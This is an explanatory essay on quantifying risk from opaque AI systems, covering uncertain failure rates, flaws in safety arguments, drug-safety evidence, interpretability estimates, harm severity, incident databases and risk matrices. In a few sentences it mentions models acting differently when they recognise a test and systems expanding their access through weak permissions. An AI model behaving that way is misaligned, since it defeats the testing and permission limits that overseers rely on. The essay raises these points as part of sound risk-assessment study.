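Suppose engineers understand one system well enough to know that it fails once in 100,000 uses, so f = 10⁻⁵. For an opaque system their central guess is the same, but they think f could lie anywhere between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, with each tenfold step in the range equally likely. This is a log-uniform distribution. Its median is 10⁻⁵, so the opaque system is as likely to be better than the understood one as to be worse. For a range from a to b, the mean is:

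mean = (b − a) / ln(b/a)

The mean here is 0.0009999/9.21, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the median. There is only a 25% chance that the rate lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but that range contributes 90% of the mean.

The mean is what belongs in the working formula N × f × h × S, provided that the uncertainty about f has nothing to do with h or S. Over a million uses, the engineers should therefore expect 10 failures from the understood system and about 109 from the opaque one. (The mean alone doesn't give the chance of at least one failure, because every use shares the same unknown rate.)

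The factor of eleven comes from the range the engineers chose, and other choices give very different results:

| Range for f | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 72 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 72 |

The top of the range affects the mean much more than the bottom does. Lowering the bottom from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ reduces the mean by only a third, but raising the top from 10⁻³ to 10⁻² multiplies it by eight. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the highest failure rate the engineers consider plausible, and they may have little evidence about that.

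Uncertainty raises the mean here because the engineers kept the median fixed and stretched the range by equal factors in both directions. A rate ten times higher than 10⁻⁵ is 9 × 10⁻⁵ above it, while a rate ten times lower is only 9 × 10⁻⁶ below it. Uncertainty does not always have this effect. If the engineers had thought that f was equally likely to be 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the mean would have stayed at 10⁻⁵. Uncertainty by factors of ten seems more realistic for a newly trained model, given how inaccurate forecasts of rare behaviour can be, but that is a judgement.

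Learning more can move the estimate either way. If the engineers discovered a safeguard that ruled out every rate above 10⁻⁴, the mean would fall to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If they discovered a fault that ruled out every rate below 10⁻⁴, it would rise to 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. Before they look, they give a 75% chance to finding the safeguard and 25% to finding the fault, and the average of the two estimates with those weights is the 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ they started with. The two must match because anyone who expected further study to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. Even without such a discovery, 10,000 tests with no failures would lower the mean to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly as low as finding the safeguard would.

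### When the safety argument may be wrong

A developer might reply that they have no such wide range, because they have an argument that puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine claims of this kind, mainly about particle accelerators. They point out that the figure holds only if the argument for it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. Then:

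P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report gives P(X|A) as 10⁻⁹. The argument looks very solid, with only a 10⁻³ chance of a flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 10⁻³. The second term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, and the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

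A 10⁻³ chance of a flaw is probably generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of its statistical results. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into an inadequate theory, an inadequate model built on a good theory, and a mistake in the calculations. With T, M and C for the soundness of each:

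P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Long arguments are vulnerable to error for the same reason. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, drew on an analysis that put the risk of creating an Earth-destroying form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in it. If each step had only a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

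After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions of the same kind are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. In this case, their corrected analysis lowered the estimated risk, to below 10⁻¹² a year.

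Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty can lower an ordinary probability as easily as raise it, and note that doubt about an argument that disaster is almost certain would push the estimate down. But when the claimed probability is 10⁻⁹, there is very little room below it, and practically any value of P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, will be higher. The correction is trivial for larger probabilities, where it may turn 10% into 10.001%, but it dominates the estimate when the claimed probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites remarks by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in the debate over such experiments, about probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is nearly reliable enough to support.

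The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it, and the 10⁻³ in their example is an assumption. A failed safety argument does not show that something is dangerous, and if the chance of disaster were still 10⁻⁹ without the argument, no correction would be needed. They discuss a version of this worry, that the formula might rule out dropping a pencil because nobody can prove it won't destroy the world. They answer that where no plausible mechanism leads to disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the risks cancel. People have proposed such mechanisms for powerful AI models, and 10⁻⁹ would be hard to defend as the chance of disaster after a model's safety argument had failed.

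A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, the probability that both are flawed is 10⁻⁶. With the other figures unchanged, the second term falls to 10⁻⁹ and the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The makers of an opaque system are at a disadvantage here because most of what they can offer is more testing, and a second series of tests may well have the same flaw as the first, for instance if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. An argument based on the system's mechanism would not depend on how the model behaves in tests.

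### The evidence from medicine

The discussion so far concerns how well people can estimate a failure rate. To find out whether opaque systems actually fail more often, researchers could compare many of them with understood systems that do similar work. Medicine, which supplied the counterexample to the argument's first premise, looks like a good place to try this. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a drug's mechanism to be known for approval, and cites the diabetes drug metformin as an example that researchers still don't fully understand.

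In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified the new drugs approved between 2013 and 2023 and listed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the FDA's 583 approvals (8.4%) and 12 of the European Medicines Agency's 424 (2.8%). They think the difference suggests that the FDA accepts more uncertainty, but they don't examine whether the drugs with unclear mechanisms turned out to be less safe.

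No published study appears to compare failure rates between drugs with known and unknown mechanisms. The closest is *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, which compares the proportions of drugs withdrawn across mechanisms of action. That could show that one mechanism is more dangerous than another, but not that a drug is more dangerous when nobody knows its mechanism. *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions* includes acetarsol, an antimicrobial whose mechanism it gives as unknown, and acitretin, a psoriasis drug that binds to a known receptor but causes birth defects. Calculating a failure rate for each kind of drug would also require the number that stayed on the market.

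A proper comparison would also have too few cases. According to *How safe are new drugs?*, Canada approved 528 new drugs from 1990 to 2009, and 19 of them (3.6%) later left the market for safety reasons. If the FDA's 8.4% applied there, about 44 of the 528 would have had unclear mechanisms, and one or two of those would have left the market at the ordinary rate. Doubling the risk would raise that to only about three, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also don't go through the same trials. *Computational analyses* notes that developers may shorten or skip the second phase of trials when they understand the mechanism well, so a drug with an unknown mechanism may have gone through more testing before release.

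Data on side effects in general give mixed evidence on whether poorly understood drugs are riskier. *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, in Pharmacy Times, reports a study that found safety problems after release in about one in three drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, counting warnings as well as withdrawals. These problems were more common for psychiatric drugs, whose mechanisms are often poorly understood, but also for biologics, which usually have well-defined targets. They were also more common for drugs approved by an accelerated route, so the amount of testing may matter as much as how well the mechanism is understood. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* describes a class of painkillers with a known target, two of which left the market because of cardiovascular side effects. Researchers knew how these drugs relieved pain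 but did not know everything else they did in the body.

There is better evidence that knowing a mechanism helps people foresee harm. *A genomic-led strategy to anticipate drug safety effects* used human genetic data to identify drug mechanisms likely to cause side effects, and compared them with those of the drugs in 269 clinical trials that had stopped early over safety or toxicity. The mechanisms in those trials had 1.7 times the odds of having been flagged by the genetic data. That's a modest improvement on guessing, but a developer who doesn't know what a drug acts on could not make the prediction.

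When people have not understood a product well enough to predict its harms, years of use have often revealed them. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports that the median delay between a drug's launch and the first report of an adverse reaction was eight years, or four for drugs launched after 1960. The median delay until the first withdrawal was 18 years, or ten for the newer drugs. A developer who releases several AI models a year has no comparable period to observe each one.

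### Intellectual debt and the failures of understood machines

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law scholar Zittrain (2022) describes relying on answers we cannot explain as taking on debt. Chemists discovered aspirin in the late 19th century, but scientists did not explain how it worked until the late 20th. People benefited from it in the meantime, and most people would say they were right to take it. Zittrain warns that machine learning is now adding to the debt quickly. The debt becomes a problem when circumstances change, because people who know only that an answer worked before cannot tell whether it still will. This supports the claim that people know less about the failures of opaque systems, but it does not establish that these systems fail more often.

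Systems that people understand also fail, sometimes disastrously. Ord and colleagues recount the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. In 1996 a leftover piece of code set off a chain of failures that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket. A search routine in the standard Java libraries, one of the simplest algorithms in computing, contained a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very long lists.

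These cases show that understanding a system does not prevent every failure, but this is consistent with the third premise, which is only that opaque systems are *more* likely to go wrong. A handful of famous accidents can't show whether opaque systems fail more often. Castle Bravo could even count as evidence for the premise, since the designers did not understand the part that went wrong. But if every surprise counts as a lack of understanding, the premise becomes true by definition and we learn nothing from it about AI in particular.

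A more serious difficulty is separating the effects of opacity from those of complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy cite problems with adaptive controllers as evidence that more complex systems tend to be riskier. They also draw on normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and depend closely on one another. A complex system is harder to understand and also has more ways to fail, so opaque systems could fail more often than simple ones even if opacity caused none of the failures. Fully explaining a neural network would not make it any less complex.

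Opacity probably causes some failures directly, because engineers can't remove a fault they can't find. After the loss of the Ariane 5, investigators traced the cause to particular code, which programmers could then change. The developer of a language model can train it to stop giving a certain bad answer, but may not know whether they have removed the cause or only one of its effects. This is a good reason to believe the third premise, but we can't tell from it how large the difference is. For many uses of language models, no understood system does the job, so there is nothing to compare the failure rate with.

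### Interpretability as evidence about failure rates

Interpretability research might supply some of the missing knowledge. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct attempts to estimate a failure probability from a network's weights. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result.

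Wu and colleagues estimate how often such a network gives an extreme output without running it on any inputs. The usual method is to run it on random inputs and count the extreme outputs. They instead start with a mathematical description of all possible inputs, consisting of their averages, how much they vary individually and together, and finer details of the shape of the distribution. They then calculate how each layer changes this description. Multiplying by the weights changes it in a simple way, and for the fixed function they use an approximation. After the last layer, they have an estimate of how the outputs are distributed.

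For networks with four layers of 256 units, the rare event was a certain value inside the network exceeding 3. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation is less accurate than guessing zero once the event is rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, around two in a million, and beat every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer. If the method worked for a language model, a developer could estimate a very low failure rate without running a huge number of tests.

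The method does not yet work for a trained network like the one behind a chatbot. Wu and colleagues tested it on networks with random, untrained weights, using random inputs from a bell curve. Even on these networks, its advantage over sampling shrank from a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They say they have good guarantees only for untrained networks. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation ignores, and they expect that finding this structure will require access to the training history. The method also requires a formula for the inputs, and nobody has one for what people type into a chatbot. Their broader conjecture, which they call bold, is that given the training history, some analysis of a network's mechanism can always match or beat any other way of estimating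 its average output.

Methods that use the internals of a trained language model are at an earlier stage. Parulekar and Liu credit Wu and Hilton (2025) with the first formal treatment of the problem for language models. It included a method based on activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing its output. But the task is to estimate the probability of a narrowly defined output, which is much more limited than estimating a failure rate across everything people might ask.

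Most interpretability research instead aims to explain how a model does some particular thing. Such an explanation can still improve a failure estimate. If researchers find that a model refuses dangerous requests by reacting to certain words, testers know to try dangerous requests without those words. If two kinds of failure have the same cause, an analyst should stop treating them as independent. Evidence that a model's calculation changes when it recognises a test would be a reason to give less weight to the tests it passes.

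To set a low upper limit on the failure rate, however, researchers would have to show that no other mechanism in the model produces the failure, and a partial explanation can't do that. Even an explanation that correctly predicted 99.9% of a model's answers would leave one in a thousand unexplained. If the model fails once in a million uses, all of its failures could be among the unexplained answers.

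## From one failure to the size of the harm

Two systems can fail equally often and still carry very different risks. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer about film history does little damage, but a program that opens the gates of a dam could have the same error rate and drown people. The working formula accounts for this difference through the spread to harm h and the average severity S.

### What stops a failure from becoming a loss

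Srivastava and Sah relate h to three features of a deployment: whether a person or the system makes the final decision, how easily a person can override the system, and how quickly somebody detects a failure. They rate each feature and use the worst rating for the whole deployment, because one weak point can let a failure through. For example, a manager with full power to cancel a payment can't use it if they first hear of the payment a week later.

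Testers can often measure h more easily than f, because they can cause a failure instead of waiting for a rare one. In Srivastava's invented refund example, they force the agent to attempt 25 refunds above its limit and count how many the payment system completes. It completes none, but h could still be as high as 14%, by the same kind of bound that applies to failure rates. The estimate also depends on the forced failures resembling those that would occur on their own.

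Monitoring lowers h only if every stage of the response works. Srivastava multiplies the chances that someone detects a failure, that they then act in time, and that their action contains it. If these are 90%, 50% and 80%, monitoring contains 36% of failures. If monitoring mostly detects failures that would have been harmless anyway, h falls by less than 36%.

The speed of a system's actions also affects severity. Knight Capital's faulty deployment reactivated old trading code, which lost the firm almost $10 million a minute. Srivastava and Sah consider what would have happened with human approval for unusual orders and a switch that halted trading after five minutes. They represent both safeguards by lowering h from 0.9 to 0.15. But the switch would have reduced S instead, by limiting the loss to about $49 million, assuming a steady rate.

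Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into those with no outside effect, those the system can reverse automatically, those people can reverse only with effort or compensation, and those nobody can reverse. For example, a company may recover money it paid to the wrong customer, but it can't take back a customer's account details once it has disclosed them to a stranger.

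### The same failure rate with more authority

Suppose a refund agent handles a million requests a year and wrongly issues a refund on one in 10,000 of them. That is 100 failures a year, and in half of them the money leaves the account, so h is 0.5. The expected loss then depends on how much the agent may pay out:

| Limit per refund | What the wrong refunds cost | Average severity | Expected loss a year |
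|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | All cost $50 | $50 | $2,500 |
| $5 million | 99% cost $50 and 1% cost $5 million | About $50,000 | About $2.5 million |
| $5 million | All cost $5 million | $5 million | $250 million |

A test of the failure rate would give the same result in all three cases. The limit caps the severity of a single failure, but the average severity also depends on what the agent does when it fails. In practice h might change too, because a bank is more likely to query a payment of $5 million than one of $50.

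Even the $50 agent could lose $5 million in under 28 hours if it got stuck in a loop and issued a refund every second. The company therefore needs a daily limit on total refunds as well as a limit on each one, and Srivastava's example has both. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions and power its task requires.

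In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy wrote that the harm done by AI was limited by the power people put directly in its control. That power is a useful upper limit on severity only if the system can't exceed its permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that weak permissions can allow a system to expand its access. When that happens, an analyst who estimates severity from the agent's written permissions will underestimate it.

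### When failures spread through connected systems

Harm can also grow after it leaves the system that failed. Perrow's normal accident theory attributes this to complexity and tight coupling, which the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* treats as separate properties. In a complex system, failures in different parts can combine in unexpected ways. In a tightly coupled system, each part depends so closely on the next that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for an absent teacher.

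Nuclear plants have both properties. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 involved four failures, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half of the reactor core melted. According to the entry, the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

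*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger among AI agents that work together. One agent passes on an error, the next accepts it as valid input, and the consequences often become broader at each step. Even if the first agent's failure rate stays the same, the total number of errors can depend heavily on how likely the other agents are to accept a wrong output. Suppose every wrong output goes to three other agents, each of which has a 20% chance of accepting it and producing a wrong output of its own. Each error then causes 0.6 further errors on average, so a single initial error leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 errors, including the first. At a 30% chance the total is 10, and at 33% it is 100. Above one in three, the expected number of new errors grows at every step until something outside the calculation stops it.

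Perrow concluded that some systems are too dangerous to build, because accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic. They agree that backup devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or make its parts less tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

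Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and defines its main concepts badly. The entry itself supports much of the first point, since it describes single-component failures as vastly more common than system accidents and attributes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes. Not every route to catastrophe involves a complex system, either. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the use of AI to build a biological weapon as a direct, linear path to harm.

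Tight coupling is probably the useful part of Perrow's account for estimating h and S. It applies to dams as well as to nuclear plants, but it doesn't provide a number. To apply it to an AI system, an analyst has to find out what the system is connected to and how much time people would have to interrupt a failure.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Catastrophes are rarer than the failures that could cause them. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the entry's figures. The US government later counted 17 US releases over 20 years with the same potential for catastrophe. None became one, because the wind blew the gas away from people, few people lived nearby, or residents had some warning. But with no catastrophes in 17 releases, the zero-failure bound only rules out, at 95% confidence, a chance above about 16% that such a release becomes one.

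Hendrycks and Mazeika use a formula that gives these outside conditions their own place:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here includes how severe and how common the danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or other systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building its plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. At Bhopal, the hazard was a large volume of toxic gas, the exposure was the population near the plant, and the vulnerability came from houses that let the gas in and people who did not know what it was.

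The multiplication sign here only means that the factors interact, so the formula doesn't produce a number by itself. It describes roughly the same quantity as N × f × h × S but splits it into different factors. The number of uses and the failure rate help determine how common the hazard is, while exposure and vulnerability affect both h and S. A leak may harm no one if nobody lives near the plant, but the harm could be enormous if a million people do. The formula also reflects that the same loss can matter more to some than to others, as when a wrong refund of $5 million might bankrupt a small shop but not a large bank.

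In an extended version, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide the result by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. They argue that humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, so the ability to cope is zero and the risk is infinite. But the formula isn't ordinary arithmetic, so dividing by zero in it doesn't show that the risk is infinite. A permanent loss of finite size still has a finite expected value. The extension is better understood as a reminder that severity depends on recovery as well as on the initial damage.

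### When rare losses supply much of the average

S is an average, and an average can depend heavily on events that almost never happen. The Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe losses like this:

P(S > s) = (m/s)^a

Here m is the smallest loss, s is any larger loss, and a determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. A small value of a means a heavy tail. Cascades near the point where errors multiply, as in the connected agents example, tend to produce heavy-tailed losses.

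When a is greater than 1, the mean is am/(a − 1), and losses above k times m contribute a share of k^(1 − a) to it. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. At a = 1, for example, losses between $1,000 and $10,000 add as much to it as losses between $10,000 and $100,000, or those in any later tenfold step, and the steps never end. Two values of a just above this limit give very different results:

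| | a = 1.2 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 6m | 2m |
| Chance that a loss exceeds 100,000m | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Share of the mean from losses that large | 10% | 0.001% |

The average of past losses can therefore mislead. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and a is 1.2, so the true mean is $6,000, and an analyst has records of 1,000 losses. There is a 37% chance that none of them exceeds about $316,000, the level that one loss in a thousand exceeds. In that case their average will typically be about $4,100. If the records instead include a single loss of $100 million, their average will be over $100,000. The analyst's estimate will be somewhat too low most of the time and occasionally far too high.

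Fitting the curve to the data doesn't solve this problem. With 100 past losses and an estimate of 1.2 for a, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. The mean could then be anywhere from about $3,300 to infinity.

An infinite mean is impossible in reality, because an accident can't kill more people than there are or destroy more wealth than exists. But a cap at that height doesn't make the average easy to estimate. Take events that each kill at least one person and at most eight billion. With a = 1.2 the average is about 6 deaths, with a = 1 it is 24, and with a = 0.8 it is about 470. In the last case a fifth of the average comes from events that kill everyone, which make up one event in 84 million. No past record can contain such an event. (These figures are not estimates for AI, and nobody has shown that harms from AI follow a Pareto distribution.)

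A cap close to ordinary losses is much more helpful. If a safeguard limited every loss to 100 times the smallest one, the average would be about 4m with a = 1.2 and 8.6m with a = 0.8. Uncertainty about a would change the estimate by a factor of about two, compared with 80 in the example with deaths. Strict limits on what a system can do therefore reduce the expected severity and make it easier to estimate.

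### What AI incident databases record

Srivastava would calculate the size of tail losses only where the analyst has a defensible distribution of losses. For AI, the public incident databases are an obvious place to look for one. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes reports from the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for ten types of harm. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. The tracker classed 567 of them (38%) under malicious actors and 314 (21%) under failures and limitations of AI systems. When Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents recorded by 2021, they found malicious intent in only eight. The two classifications differ, but many of the incidents now in the database involve misuse, which the formula for failures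 leaves out.

Giudici and colleagues used versions of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, to measure how unevenly severity ratings are spread across incidents. Ratings for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harm were the most concentrated. A high index can mean that a few incidents did most of the damage, or that almost no incident involved that kind of harm. On an undated page, MIT reports only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

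These ratings can't be used to estimate how heavy the tail is, because a 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a 2 and the scale stops at 5 however bad the incident was. The ratings are also imprecise. When two experts independently rated the harms in ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement was only "fair", at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tracker's ratings come from language models, and several models agreed with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other. That is encouraging for automation, but the experts' initial agreement was a low standard and ten incidents is a very small sample.

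How incidents get into a database matters even more. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, and MIT warns that its reliance on voluntary reports introduces some sampling bias. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly have led to an incident) and unrelated events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm, because people report so few harms.

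That lower bound applies to the number of harms, not to their average severity. Suppose AI systems cause 100,000 minor harms and 10 severe ones in a year, and a database includes every severe harm but only one in a thousand of the minor ones. The database will contain 110 incidents, 9% of them severe, although only 0.01% of all the harms were severe. An analyst who took S from this database and f from tests would greatly overestimate the expected loss, because the tests count many small failures that nobody reports.

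Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. MIT finds that reported incidents with moderate or severe harm of several kinds almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. People may have used AI more, reported incidents more often, or suffered worse harm per incident, and only the last would be an increase in S.

### Whether opacity makes failures more severe

According to the fourth premise of the black-box argument, the scale of the consequences comes from a system's power. The refund agent fits this view, since its limits determine the most it can pay out, whether or not anyone understands how it works. But opacity can bring the actual loss closer to that maximum, mainly by delaying the response. If wrong refunds go out at $1,000 an hour, the company loses $2,000 if it stops them after two hours and $48,000 if it takes two days.

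*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how opacity could make a failure in a group of AI agents more harmful. The cause is hard to diagnose and correct, so the breakdown lasts longer and could become catastrophic. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, also lists opaque decisions among the reasons AI systems are vulnerable to failures that spread. Both papers give plausible mechanisms, but neither measures the delay or the extra harm.

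Perrow's theory also lists limited understanding as a feature of complex systems, and Three Mile Island shows how much it can worsen an accident. One remedy would be to have AI systems explain their failures, but Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a wrong explanation could further delay the diagnosis, as two conflicting pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island. They think an AI that reported only a malfunction would be easier to fix than one that gave a misleading reason for it.

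Opacity can also hide how far a failure has spread. If a programmer finds that ordinary software mishandles refunds dated 29 February, they can search for every refund with that date. But if a neural network has approved some bad refunds for no reason anyone can identify, the company may have to check every refund, and the affected customers or accounts may keep losing money in the meantime.

On the other hand, people can often limit the damage without understanding the cause. The company can withdraw the agent's access to payments, and its bank records show every refund regardless of why the agent issued it. Dulac and colleagues make the same point with lifeboats, which ships can carry without anyone predicting every cause of sinking. Limiting damage this way works less well in a tightly coupled system, where switching off one part can harm everything that depends on it. The operators also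 have to decide when to switch that part back on, and if they don't know why it failed, they can't be sure it won't fail again.

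## Ways of combining probability and severity

An analyst who has estimated both the probability and the severity of a harm still needs a rule for judging them together. Suppose system A has a 10% annual chance of an accident that kills ten people, and system B has a one-in-a-million annual chance of an accident that kills a million. Each has an expected loss of one death a year, yet few people would call them the same risk, and the rules that engineers and regulators use lead to different conclusions about which is worse.

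### Expected loss

An analyst who multiplies probability by severity to get expected loss ranks A and B equal, because both average 100 deaths a century. But over a century A is almost certain (99.997%) to have at least one accident, while B has only a 0.01% chance of having any.

The main advantage of expected losses is that they can be added across systems. Five systems like A and three like B together have an expected loss of eight deaths a year, whether or not their failures are linked. Limit lines and tail measures, discussed below, don't combine so simply.

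Expected loss also treats each death as equally bad, however many other people die in the same accident. Some analysts give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of deaths x to a power α greater than 1:

weighted loss = p × x^α

With α = 1.2, B is ten times as bad as A, and with α = 2 it is 100,000 times as bad. Each person who dies loses as much in a large accident as in a small one, but one reason for the extra weight is that a million deaths at once could also overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government. However, an analyst can include those harms in the severity directly, and raising α as well would then count them twice.

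The tie between A and B assumes that somebody knows B's probability. Thirty years of records would include about three accidents from A, enough for a rough check of A's probability. Checking B's with the zero-failure bound would take three million years without an accident. If B is opaque, its makers may only be able to say that its yearly probability lies between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, with each tenfold step equally likely. As with the uncertain failure rate earlier, the mean is then about 11 times the median, so B's expected loss rises to 11 deaths a year and no longer equals A's.

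### Screening by severity or by probability

Regulators can't assess every system fully. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, describe how a regulator might screen systems on either severity or probability before looking at the other. A severity-first regulator assesses how bad the harm could be and estimates probabilities only for systems above a severity threshold. A probability-first regulator does the reverse.

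If the severity threshold is 1,000 deaths, the regulator excludes A and then considers whether one in a million is an acceptable probability for B. If the regulator instead starts with a probability threshold of one in a thousand a year, it excludes B and examines only A further.

Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the order of the tests matters because each order selects different systems. This holds only if the thresholds change with the order. If a system had to exceed both 1,000 deaths and a probability of one in a thousand to count as high-risk, neither A nor B would qualify, whichever test came first. The thresholds probably would change, since a regulator who has set aside the systems that could do little harm has more resources to investigate much smaller probabilities in the rest.

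Screening by severity first is more practical for opaque systems because people can often judge how much harm a system could do from its permissions and connections, even if they can't measure how often it fails. Screening by probability first depends on the number they know least about, and if it excludes a system by mistake, nobody examines that system further.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Its designer colours each cell in advance, usually from green for low risk to red for high, so the analyst only has to find the right cell. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of EU commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, accepts matrices for risk estimates and gives "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high" as one example.

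The ranking of A and B depends on how the bands are drawn. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, adapted a set from the UK's National Health Service. Its top severity band includes any incident leading to death, so A and B both belong there. B's probability is in the lowest frequency band. A's probability of 10% falls in a small gap between the two highest bands, since one ends at 0.099 and the other begins above 0.1. In either band, A ranks far above B, because the scale was made for hospitals and doesn't distinguish ten deaths from a million. Separate severity bands for tens, thousands and millions of deaths could easily reverse the ranking.

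Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identified a deeper problem. A matrix can rank risks worse than chance. His proof, which Vatanpour and colleagues restate, uses a grid with two bands on each side. A hazard is high-risk if both its frequency and its severity are high, low-risk if both are low, and medium-risk otherwise. Frequency and severity trade off exactly:

frequency = z − severity

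Let both scales run from 0 to 1, with the boundary between low and high at 0.5, and let z be 0.75. Writing s for severity, the true risk is:

risk = s × (0.75 − s) = 0.375² − (s − 0.375)²

The risk is greatest at s = 0.375 and falls as s moves away in either direction. Frequency and severity are both low when s lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the low-risk cell contains exactly the hazards closest to the peak, all with a true risk above 0.125. The remaining hazards have one high rating and one low rating, which makes them medium-risk, but their true risk is 0.125 or less. The matrix therefore wrongly ranks every medium-risk hazard above every low-risk one.

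If the hazards lie evenly along the line, 44% of random pairs include one from each category, and the matrix ranks all of these pairs wrongly. In the other 56%, both hazards have the same rating, so the analyst has to guess and is right about half the time. That gives 28% correct, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

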